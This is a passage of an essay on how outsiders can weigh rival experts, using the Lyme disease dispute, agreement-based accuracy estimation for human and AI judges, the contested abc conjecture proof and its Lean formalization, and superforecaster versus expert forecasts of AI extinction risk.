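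Levy seems right about disputes in which both sides can produce professors, statistics and accusations of bias. His argument is weaker for eclipse predictions, because anyone can see the sky go dark without trusting astronomers. He replies that disputes with clear records soon end, but an expert's success on settled questions can still be a reason to trust them on an open one. Levy relies on records himself when he says we should side with a field's own experts against trespassers unless there are clear signs that the field is corrupt. His example of such a sign is a bad track record for the field as a whole.

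Grundmann is more hopeful than Levy, though he agrees that most of the usual tests are weak. Telling laypeople to follow the majority of experts is circular unless they have some other way to recognise an expert. He suggests that they first identify experts by their membership of the scientific community, because science normally selects people through training, competition and criticism. They can then follow the consensus among its members, but should stop doing so if they learn that a field isn't working properly, for example because it excludes dissent.

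This would have worked for the nitrogen oxide debate. It works less well for someone who suspects that climate science excludes dissent, because the two sides also disagree about whether it does. Such a person needs evidence from outside the consensus, such as projections that have had time to succeed or fail, or differences in training that predate the dispute.

Nora can use some of this evidence. She can find out whether either doctor has studied Lyme disease, who pays them, and whether either has misrepresented research in the past. Dishonesty would be a good reason to distrust a doctor, though an honest doctor may still be incompetent. She would learn very little from her own recovery, but she could learn a lot from a trial comparing many patients on long courses of antibiotics with similar patients on dummy pills. She could understand the result without being able to run the trial, though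 she would have to trust the people who ran it.

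## Estimating the accuracy of judges when no one knows the answers

Goldman's astronomer earns a track record when a predicted eclipse occurs. Judges often have to wait much longer to learn the answer, or never learn it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed that we can sometimes estimate how often each judge is wrong without knowing the answers, using only the pattern of the judges' agreements and disagreements.

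Their data came from five anaesthetists who read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, but nobody knew which ratings were correct. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

The method starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the most common rating. It treats these answers as correct and calculates how often each anaesthetist makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to revise the answers, giving more weight to the anaesthetists who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. Later rounds can overturn the majority's opinion.

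*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalysed the ratings with a modern version of the method. It left almost no doubt about the correct category for 40 of the 45 patients, and most of the estimated mistakes were off by only one point on the scale. The original version often gives error rates of exactly zero, which Pullin and colleagues consider implausible. Their version avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that raters choose the right category about 60% of the time.

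### Three judges and three equations

A simpler case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose two judges answer many yes-or-no questions. The first is right with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate *a* is:

*a* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives:

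2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

If a judge is right with probability *p*, the judge's edge over guessing is 2*p* − 1. The edge is 0 for someone who tosses a coin, 1 for someone who is always right, and negative for someone who is wrong more often than right. When two judges answer yes-or-no questions and err independently, twice their agreement rate, minus one, equals the product of their edges. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) derive the same relationship in terms of error rates in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*.

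Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of the questions. Their edges then multiply to 0.48. A could be right 90% of the time and B 80%, or the other way round, or A could be perfect and B right 74% of the time. With one equation and two unknowns, agreement alone can't show who is better, however many questions they answer. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to just two AI classifiers, but it started from 400 labels made by people.

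A third judge, C, makes the problem solvable. Suppose C agrees with A on 66% of the questions and with B on 62%. The three equations are:

- A's edge × B's edge = 0.48
- A's edge × C's edge = 0.32
- B's edge × C's edge = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives the square of A's edge, which is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. B's edge is 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6 and C's is 0.32 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4, so B is right 80% of the time and C 70%.

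But 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8. If A's edge is −0.8, then B's is −0.6 and C's is −0.4, and the three are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Each pair would still agree as often as before. A and B, for example, would both be right on 2% of the questions and both wrong on 72%, so they would again agree on 74%.

To rule out this mirror solution, we have to assume something about the judges. Platanios and colleagues assume that they all do better than chance, while Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest assuming that most do. In this example, we only need to know that any one of the three does better than chance, because the edges must all have the same sign. This assumption doesn't favour A over B, so either can make it without begging the question against the other. It would, however, beg the question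 against someone who thinks the whole field does worse than chance.

Real judges may also be better at one kind of answer than the other. A radiologist might miss many diseased lungs but rarely see disease in a healthy one. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, show that three judges are still just enough to estimate the error rates. Each judge has two unknown error rates, and the share of patients with the disease is also unknown, which makes seven unknowns. Three judges can give eight patterns of yes and no. Since the total number of patients is fixed, the counts of these patterns give seven independent figures.

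In one of Walter and Irwig's examples, three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. All three saw none in 1,513 men and some in 34, and they disagreed about the other 145. Walter and Irwig estimated that radiologists 1 and 3 missed about a quarter of the real cases and raised false alarms for about 1% of the men without thickening. Radiologist 2 seemed worse, missing 36% of the real cases and raising false alarms for 3.5% of the men without thickening.

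Walter and Irwig don't conclude that reader 2 was the worst radiologist. Reader 2 may have been using different criteria, or readers 1 and 3 may have been making the same mistakes. Estimating the model's seven unknowns took all seven figures, so none were left to test whether the mistakes were independent. That test requires at least four judges, and even then it can easily miss a link between their mistakes.

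### Judges who make the same mistakes

Suppose A and B are each right 70% of the time, but B copies all of A's answers. C works alone and is right 90% of the time. A and B agree on every question, so their edges seem to multiply to 1. Each agrees with C on 66% of the questions (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), so either one's edge multiplied by C's seems to be 0.32. The square of A's edge is then 1 × 0.32 ÷ 0.32 = 1. According to the formula, A and B are perfect, and C, the best of the three, is right only 66% of the time.

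Much less copying than this is enough to reverse the ranking. The table shows the estimates if B copies A on only some questions and answers the rest independently, still with 70% accuracy.

| Share of questions on which B copies A | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| 20% | 79% | 78% |
| 50% | 88% | 71% |
| All | 100% | 66% |

Judges can make the same errors without copying each other. Walter and Irwig expect doctors with similar training to misjudge the same patients in similar ways. The method then underestimates how often those doctors are wrong, and a doctor with different training may look less skilled than they are. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes the same problem with laboratory tests that work on the same biological principle.

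There isn't enough information to estimate both the judges' accuracy and the links between their mistakes. Platanios and colleagues show that with *N* judges there are always *N* more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many solutions fit the data. They choose the one in which the mistakes are as close to independent as possible. In their experiments on two real datasets, this gave estimates within a few percentage points of the judges' true accuracy. But in the copying example it would give the same wrong answer as before, that A and B are perfect, because perfect judges have no mistakes to share.

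### What this means for rival schools

Members of a school of thought are similarly linked by shared training and premises. Suppose doctors who believe in chronic Lyme and mainstream doctors who reject it answer the same yes-or-no questions about hundreds of patients. Each doctor gives the answer implied by their own school's premises 90% of the time and gives the opposite answer at random the other 10%. The two schools' premises imply the same answer for 60% of the patients. Two doctors from the same school will then agree 82% of the time, and two from different schools about 56%.

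If the mainstream premises always lead to the right answer, mainstream doctors are right 90% of the time and rival doctors 58%. If the rival premises always lead to the right answer, these figures are reversed. The agreement rates are the same in both cases, so asking the doctors about more patients would never show which school is right.

The three-judge formula gives a definite answer anyway, but it rates whichever school has the majority on the panel as more accurate. With two mainstream doctors and one from the rival school, it estimates the accuracy of the mainstream doctors at 90% and that of the third at 58%. With one mainstream doctor and two rivals, the estimates are reversed, with the rivals at 90% and the mainstream doctor at 58%.

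Parisi and colleagues study the case where some judges form a "cartel" that aims at a target other than the truth. They show that a cartel can be detected because the agreement rates no longer fit the pattern that independent judges would produce. They also propose a way to combine opinions that resists a small cartel better than majority voting does, even if nobody knows who its members are. But the truth and the cartel's target play the same role in their equations, so the method relies on the cartel being small. In a dispute between two schools, the smaller school may be right.

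An outsider could break the tie without being an especially good judge. Suppose the mainstream premises are correct, and the outsider is right only 70% of the time but makes mistakes unrelated to either school. The outsider would then agree with mainstream doctors 66% of the time and with their rivals 53%. The neutral reviewers that O'Connor and Weatherall suggest for Lyme disease could be such outsiders, but evidence of their neutrality would have to come from their training and history rather than their answers.

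### Panels of AI judges

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Many combine several models into a panel, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

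If *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, then *k* judges are worth about this many independent ones:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

The correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with equally correlated mistakes would not raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time on these sentences, slightly worse than the majority vote, although it did slightly better than the vote on another dataset.

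Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the most common human answer isn't always the only reasonable one. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar mistakes of any two models.

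Models also share mistakes about law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but finding out which model is best requires an answer key.

A single AI judge can also do to other models what Ann did to Beth. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) graded models' answers using another model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself.

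Agreement among AI judges is still a common argument for trusting them. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, four AI judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with an agreement of 0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Magis-Bench* presents this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality, but they could also have agreed because they all gave higher scores to longer or better formatted answers.

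Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that scores alone can't always distinguish these explanations. In their simplest model, every judge's score depends partly on the quality of an answer and partly on a surface feature such as its length. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, swapping them leaves the overall pattern of scores unchanged, so even an unlimited number of scores wouldn't show which was quality.

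Shin and Sala address this by adding formatting to the answers, swapping the order of two answers or having a model cut out repetition, while trying to keep the content the same. If a judge's score shifts, the judge is probably responding to something other than quality. They then give less weight to the scoring patterns that these changes affect most. This beat every other method they tried on 11 of 12 datasets. It reduced the average scoring error by up to 26.8% and raised accuracy on yes-or-no and preference questions by up to 5.3 percentage points.

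The method only detects biases that somebody has thought to test for, and it depends on the rewrites leaving quality unchanged. It also isn't fully automatic, since Shin and Sala used a separate validation set to choose the rewrites and settings. But it gives an independent reason to distrust a judge, and the same idea could work for people. If Lyme specialists rated a study more highly when they thought it came from their own school, that would be evidence of bias whichever school was right.

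### Disagreement as an alarm

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement between judges to limit how accurate they can be, without assuming anything about their independence. If two judges give different answers to the same question, they can't both be right. So if they disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them and can't both be more than 85% accurate. If the job requires 90% accuracy, at least one of them isn't good enough.

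This argument needs no answer key and never raises a false alarm, provided the questions have right answers. But it can't show which judge has failed or detect a mistake that both judges make. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that any answer key someone offers can be treated as one more judge, because it may be wrong too.

A few reliable answers can show which judges are more accurate, which no amount of agreement between the judges can do. In the copying example, C disagrees with A and B on 34% of the questions and is right on about four-fifths of those. If someone found the answers to ten of the disputed questions, there is a 96% chance that C would be right on at least six. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise holds that correcting for an AI judge's errors requires some answers labelled by people.

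Those ten questions would have to be typical of the rest. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an AI judge's error rate can depend on what it is judging, so a rate measured on one AI agent's work may not hold for another's. Human experts may have the same problem, because the questions we can settle now are often the easier ones.

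## The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

Mathematicians seldom have to estimate each other's error rates, because anyone with the right training can check a proof line by line. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture is an exception. Since 2012, very able mathematicians have disagreed about whether it is a proof, and each side has an explanation for the other's error.

The conjecture is about sums of whole numbers with no common factor, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The only primes that divide any of these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, far below 128. In most such sums, the product is larger than the total. For example, in 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and their product is 330.

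Cathy O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states the conjecture exactly. It concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c* of positive whole numbers with no common prime factor. Let *d* be the product of the distinct primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For every ε above zero, only finitely many of these sums have *c* greater than *d* raised to the power 1 + ε. The sum 3 + 125 = 128, for which *d* is 30, is one of these exceptions when ε is 0.4, because 30 to the power 1.4 is about 117, but not when ε is 0.5, because 30 to the power 1.5 is about 164.

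### From the papers to the stalemate

In August 2012, Mochizuki, of Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences, released four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and derived the abc conjecture from it. The papers fill over 700 journal pages, use a lot of new terminology and rely on many years of his earlier work. His colleagues ran seminars and workshops, but many outside experts couldn't even tell which steps they would have to check. Project LANA (2026), an international group trying to check the theory by computer, recounts this history in its interim report.

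In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, later that year. Stix specialises in anabelian geometry, the field that IUT grew out of. Scholze and Stix reported a serious gap in the third paper, where Mochizuki derives Corollary 3.12, the inequality that is supposed to lead to abc, from Theorem 3.11. In their opinion, small changes couldn't fix the proof. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory by merging objects that he keeps separate, so their objection didn't apply to his actual theory.

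Mochizuki's four papers came out in 2021 in his own institute's journal. The critics said the gap in the proof was still there. In 2023 the Japanese businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential flaw in inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), on which the proof is based.

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, takes a third position. He agrees with Scholze and Stix that Mochizuki's papers don't establish Corollary 3.12, but he thinks the strategy is sound and that his own work supplies what is missing. Scholze and Mochizuki both reject this, but their rejections don't support the same conclusion, since Mochizuki thinks the proof needs no repair and Scholze thinks Joshi's repair fails.

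### Two copies of the whole numbers

Mochizuki turns the abc conjecture into a question about elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations. Each curve has a height, a number that roughly measures how complicated the curve is. The conjecture follows if the height can't be too large compared with the primes involved.

To explain how he tries to limit the height, Mochizuki imagines two labelled copies of a number system, such as the whole numbers (*On the Formalization of IUT*, 2026). A link joins each number in one copy to its *N*th power in the other. If *N* is 2, the link joins 3 to 9, 5 to 25 and 15 to 225. The link preserves multiplication, since 3 × 5 = 15 and 9 × 25 = 225. It doesn't preserve addition, since 3 + 5 = 8 and the link joins 8 to 64, but 9 + 25 = 34. Anyone who forgets the labels and treats linked numbers as equal will conclude that 3 = 9.

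In this simple model, the height of a number is its logarithm, so the link multiplies heights by *N*. Now suppose someone could show that a curve's height *h* nevertheless stays the same, apart from a small error *C*. Then:

*N* × *h* ≤ *h* + *C*

Subtracting *h* from both sides and dividing by *N* − 1 gives *h* ≤ *C* ÷ (*N* − 1), so the height can't be large. Mochizuki says IUT achieves something like this. His method rebuilds enough of the two copies inside a common container to compare them, using only the structure they share, mainly multiplication and certain groups of symmetries.

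This isn't absurd, because a link that ignores addition can still preserve some facts. For example, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, and that of their squares, 144 and 324, is 36, the square of 6. LANA gives a more striking example, in which two number systems add in completely different ways but share facts about divisors. It warns that this toy model is far too simple to explain the real argument.

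The theory measures sizes on several copies of the number line, and Scholze and Stix drew a diagram matching the copies with one another. They found that one route through the diagram leaves a size unchanged, while another multiplies it by the average of the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, where *k* depends on a prime number used in the construction. If *k* is 50, that average is 858.5. The routes can agree only if the proof allows an error of this size, and then it proves nothing. In the simple model, it would be like allowing an extra factor of *N* on the right-hand side. The inequality would then be that *N* × *h* is at most *N* × (*h* + *C*), which is true of every height.

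Mochizuki accepts that this mismatch appears if you use one system of addition and multiplication for everything. He says his proof instead measures a single object in two ways and makes the comparison on one side of the link. The two sides therefore agree that merging all the copies invalidates the argument, but disagree about whether Mochizuki has a valid way to compare sizes without merging them.

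### Who has studied the theory enough?

Mochizuki attributed the criticism to ignorance of basic material. Ivan Fesenko, a number theorist and one of the theory's best-known supporters, held that only people who had studied the theory for years could judge it. Neither said outright, as Vera did of Paul, that the critics must be wrong because the conclusion is right. But the charge of ignorance comes close to this if the evidence for it is that Scholze and Stix merged the copies. To someone who doesn't know whether the proof can work without merging them, the merging shows only that the two sides disagree. It would be different if Scholze or Stix had misstated a standard theorem that everybody accepts.

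Study time is more promising, since we can ask how many months someone has spent on the papers without asking whether the proof works. It is also plausibly relevant, because the theory is long and unfamiliar, and its supporters warned early on that intuitions from ordinary arithmetic geometry would mislead newcomers. LANA's members include experts in neighbouring fields, yet after more than two years they call their collective knowledge immature and still take many of the theory's results on trust. A mathematician is surely a better judge of IUT after a year of studying it than after a week.

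It is hard to decide when someone has studied enough. If a critic studies the theory for years and still rejects Corollary 3.12, a supporter can say that the critic never really understood it. "Has studied it enough" then just means "accepts the proof". To avoid this, supporters would have to name a test beforehand that a person could pass while still rejecting the corollary. Mochizuki himself says that the work that came before IUT has never caused any dispute, so they could, for example, set problems from that work. Someone who failed would be a poor judge of the theory, whether or not the proof has a gap.

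Even a good test wouldn't make the agreement of long-term students very strong evidence, because people who doubt a theory tend to stop studying it. Mochizuki describes a similar vicious cycle. Outsiders say they can't motivate themselves to study the papers seriously until they are confident the theory is correct, and supporters reply that nobody can properly understand the logic without studying the papers in detail.

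Suppose 100 mathematicians start reading a flawed theory, and after a month 80 of them doubt it. Over the next several years, nine in ten of the doubters give up, but only one in five of the others do. If nobody changes their mind, 8 doubters and 16 believers remain. Two-thirds of the people who have studied the theory longest now accept it, although four-fifths of those who started had doubts. The journal's decision to publish may be skewed in a similar way, since anyone able to referee the papers probably came from the small group who had kept going.

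Critics of Mochizuki's proof can't discredit it just by counting the mathematicians who reject it. A mathematician who has never opened the papers and rejects the proof because Scholze does adds no evidence beyond Scholze's own judgment. Scholze and Stix don't have this problem, because they gave a mathematical reason that other people could examine.

O'Neil would put the burden on Mochizuki. Three months after the papers appeared, she wrote that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. This is a sensible rule about who should do the work, since nobody can spend years on every long manuscript that claims a famous result. But we can't use it to judge how reliable anyone is, because an author can be right and explain things badly, and experts can be convinced by a mistake.

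Past results don't help us choose between the two sides either. Mochizuki made his name in the 1990s by proving a major conjecture in anabelian geometry, and Scholze's record is at least as impressive. The quarrel has also affected people outside it. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that mathematicians are now trying to separate anabelian geometry from the dispute.

### What a proof checker settles

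Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains why writing proofs in Lean is hard for people. Human authors skip obvious steps and cite centuries of published results, while a Lean proof must contain every step and can build only on the small part of mathematics already formalized. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems along the way.

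Computer checking can replace some of the trust that mathematicians otherwise place in people. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), researchers cannot personally verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. If a paper comes with a formal proof, other researchers can build on it wherever it was published.

A complete Lean proof of abc would make the argument about study time irrelevant. The conjecture involves only addition, multiplication and primes, so any mathematician could confirm that it had been stated correctly in Lean. Nobody would have to understand the thousands of definitions used in the proof. If one of them were badly chosen, either the proof would still establish abc or Lean would reject it.

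If a Lean proof is unfinished, the dispute can move to the parts that Lean hasn't checked. The person writing the code can have Lean assume a difficult step, and Lean will then confirm only that the conclusion follows if the assumption is true. The code may also define a disputed term so loosely that a claim becomes easy to prove but useless for the rest of the argument. If an attempt to formalize a theory fails, the theory's author can say that the code mistranslates it. Lean could show that abc is true, but it can't check whether a failed translation was faithful to Mochizuki's papers.

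In his April 2026 notes on Lean, Mochizuki is mainly interested in using it to record the logic of IUT precisely and communicate it to others, rather than to check whether he is right. He thinks this logic is rather simple. He also hopes a machine-checked record could give people confidence in the theory regardless of anyone's social or political standing, which would break the vicious cycle.

His plan has five stages, and his group was still early in stage one, the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. To formalize this passage, he split it at a halfway point he calls "3.11.5", which isn't in the original papers. The code he describes covers only the second half, from 3.11.5 to 3.12, so it could be flawless and still not settle the dispute if the difficulty lies in getting to 3.11.5. His group was working on code for the first half.

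He says the existing code records the logic of the last part "in a nonnegatable fashion". But he also calls the code skeletal, and says its success depends on how well the mathematicians reading it understand the basic set-up and the main issues. So readers still have to ask who has studied the theory enough, which Lean was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What Project LANA found

Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University in Japan leads LANA, and its other core members are Johan Commelin, Kiran Kedlaya, Adam Topaz and Hoshi. They set out to formalize IUT in Lean, but spent most of 2025 first turning the dispute over Corollary 3.12 into statements precise enough to formalize. They repeatedly got stuck at the same place, which they called the "wall". They managed to describe it fairly clearly at a meeting in San Diego in February 2026.

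The impasse concerns matching two copies of the number line. The copies are like two unmarked rulers. You can always match them by stretching one, and you can do it in infinitely many ways, so to compare lengths on one with lengths on the other, you need a particular match, not just the knowledge that one exists.

IUT provides two matches. One comes directly from the object whose size Mochizuki wants to measure, in its own number system. The other comes from his roundabout reconstruction, which discards most of that system and rebuilds what is needed from the shared structure. The second match depends on a choice, which LANA calls *S*. LANA's problem is to prove that the two matches are the same for some suitable *S*. LANA believes that this would imply Corollary 3.12, and with it the abc conjecture. LANA hasn't proved that the matches are the same and couldn't find a proof in Mochizuki's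 papers, though it says the claim isn't obviously false.

ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), a statement released with the report in July, puts the complaint more simply. Mochizuki calls his two calculations of the same size "tautologically equivalent", but the papers don't clearly explain why. They also don't explain how to identify which of the reconstruction's many possible results matches the object he started with.

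LANA found a similar problem with one of Mochizuki's definitions. He says his method's output is "linked" to its input by a kind of matching. In LANA's simplified version of the theory, any two objects of the relevant type can be matched in this way, so calling them linked gives no information. LANA concludes that the term needs a more precise definition before anyone can formalize it. A human reader might pass over the word or take it to mean something stronger, but a Lean programmer has to choose a meaning. The proof may work with one meaning and fail with another.

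After the San Diego meeting, Topaz wrote a skeleton of the argument in Lean up to the wall, and Mochizuki's group wrote code to fill in the missing step. LANA welcomed the exchange, but said the new code still contained many black boxes, parts assumed without proof, and that nobody had yet got past the wall. Mochizuki and LANA now have a common language, but they still disagree about whether he has proved the step.

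LANA partly agrees with Scholze and Stix. It agrees that their diagram gives inconsistent answers, and that allowing for the difference would make the inequality too weak to prove abc. Like them, it places the difficulty at the same step and connects it with matching copies of the number line. But it doesn't think Mochizuki's intended argument has to use their diagram, so the inconsistency doesn't by itself show that the argument fails. Scholze and Stix also left out parts of the theory that, according to Mochizuki, make the comparison possible. LANA takes no position on how hard the gap would be to fill.

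ZEN University says the group is still suspending judgment because the gap may be real or may reflect the group's own lack of understanding. Many members think the original paper doesn't contain a proof that could be formalized, but not all members agreed.

LANA has some ties to the dispute. Hoshi works at Mochizuki's institute and helped to explain the theory to others from early on, and Kawakami, who offered the million-dollar prize, gave financial support. If anything, we would expect these ties to produce a report friendly to Mochizuki, so the group's failure to complete his proof carries more weight. Its members also spent much longer on the disputed step than Scholze and Stix spent in Kyoto, and a few of them know the theory well, so it is hard to maintain that people see a problem at Corollary 3.12 only because they haven't studied it. None of this shows that Scholze and Stix were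 right to call the problem beyond easy repair.

Mochizuki could still object to LANA's simplifications, since the group replaced one of the theory's central objects with what it calls a "nearly equivalent substitute". But he uses LANA's name for that object in his own April notes, so the two sides seem close on this definition at least.

### A proof by another route

On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague, working closely with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and many other famous results in number theory. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that they had so far released only the theorem statements in Lean. The word "sorry", which Lean users write when they leave a proof out, stood in place of each proof. Alpöge said the proofs would follow soon. In November he had announced a proof of the Riemann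 hypothesis, also built with Claude, and the teams behind Lean certified it the next day.

Alpöge wrote that the key to the new results was finding the right definition. Woit (2026) points out in *The Singularity* that Alpöge hadn't yet published that definition. Mathematicians may therefore soon have another proof of abc that depends on a new idea hardly anyone has studied. This time, once the Lean proof is public, they can check that abc is true before they understand the idea, and nobody will need to ask who has spent enough years studying it.

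None of this would show that Mochizuki's proof is sound. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, just as Vera could misread the figures and still be right about interest rates. Suppose someone thinks Mochizuki's proof has a 10% chance of working, and that abc has a 95% chance of being true even if the proof fails. Learning that abc is true should raise the 10% only to about 10.5%, because abc is almost as likely to be true if the proof fails as if it works.

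Woit, a longtime critic who calls Mochizuki's work a "non-proof", asked readers of his blog not to comment on what the announcement means for that work. Mochizuki's supporters would be wrong to treat the announcement as a vindication. They still need to show that the two ways of matching the number lines agree, and the truth of Alpöge's theorem alone doesn't show this.

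## Superforecasters and AI specialists on the risk from AI

Anyone with a computer can check a finished Lean proof, but a forecast that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 is harder to check, because we would have to wait until 2100, and if it came true almost nobody would be left to check it. Humanity's survival would also be weak evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 3% and another at 0.38%. The first gives survival a 97% chance and the second gives it 99.62%, so survival would multiply the odds in the second forecaster's favour by 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who had trusted them equally would then favour the second by 50.7% to 49.3%.

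The first figure is the median forecast of a group of AI experts in 2022, and the second is the median for a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-run predictions about world events.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected these forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The proposal for the project, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, says that long-term debates tend to stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together two groups with different grounds for claiming to know about humanity's future. The experts had studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or similar dangers. The superforecasters had predicted world events accurately in earlier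 tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. A summary that the Institute wrote with Rose Hadshar reverses these numbers, but it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, so there must have been more than 80.

The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters'. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the AI experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters,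 both groups gave AI the largest share.

Such small probabilities are hard to state reliably. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Nobody has shown that experts or superforecasters are as easily swayed by the answer format, and they are more used to thinking in probabilities. But their estimates of 3% and 0.38% differ only by a factor of about eight, which is tiny compared with the difference in the public survey.

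A superforecaster who said "the risk is tiny, so these experts must be alarmists" would be making Vera's argument about Paul, and an expert could make the same argument in reverse. But there is also an independent reason to take each group seriously. The superforecasters have good records on questions about the next two years or so, though nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about the end of the century. The AI experts know how the technology works, but that doesn't make them good at estimating the probability of its effects on the world.

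We also have reason to doubt that the experts who stayed to the end were typical of their field. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. We can establish these facts without knowing how dangerous AI is, but they give us no reason to think the experts were wrong.

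Participants in the four-stage tournament worked in teams and revised their forecasts and written reasons. The organisers paid them for persuading others. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. Some participants later blamed the format. One remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another doubted that comment threads were suited to such a complicated subject.

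### Predicting what the others will say

Nobody could yet check the forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. Besides giving their own forecasts, participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. The organisers hoped that predicting these answers accurately would require a real understanding of the other side's position.

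People with high scores tended to be less worried. The table uses Hadshar's figures to compare the medians of each group's top-scoring fifth with those of the whole group.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

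The differences are even bigger for extinction from any cause. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the top fifth of superforecasters put the risk at 0.4% and the bottom fifth at 7%. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. *The Returns to Science* suggests that the people who best understand their opponents' arguments plausibly see the least risk.

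That may be true, but reciprocal scoring can't show that they are right. Suppose the real risk is 3%, and a shared mistake leads 90 out of 100 forecasters to say 0.4%. Someone who predicts that the median will be 0.4% gets a perfect score. Someone who sees the mistake, and expects most of the others to see it too, gets a bad one. As with the panels of judges who make the same errors, the forecasters' agreement hides their mistake.

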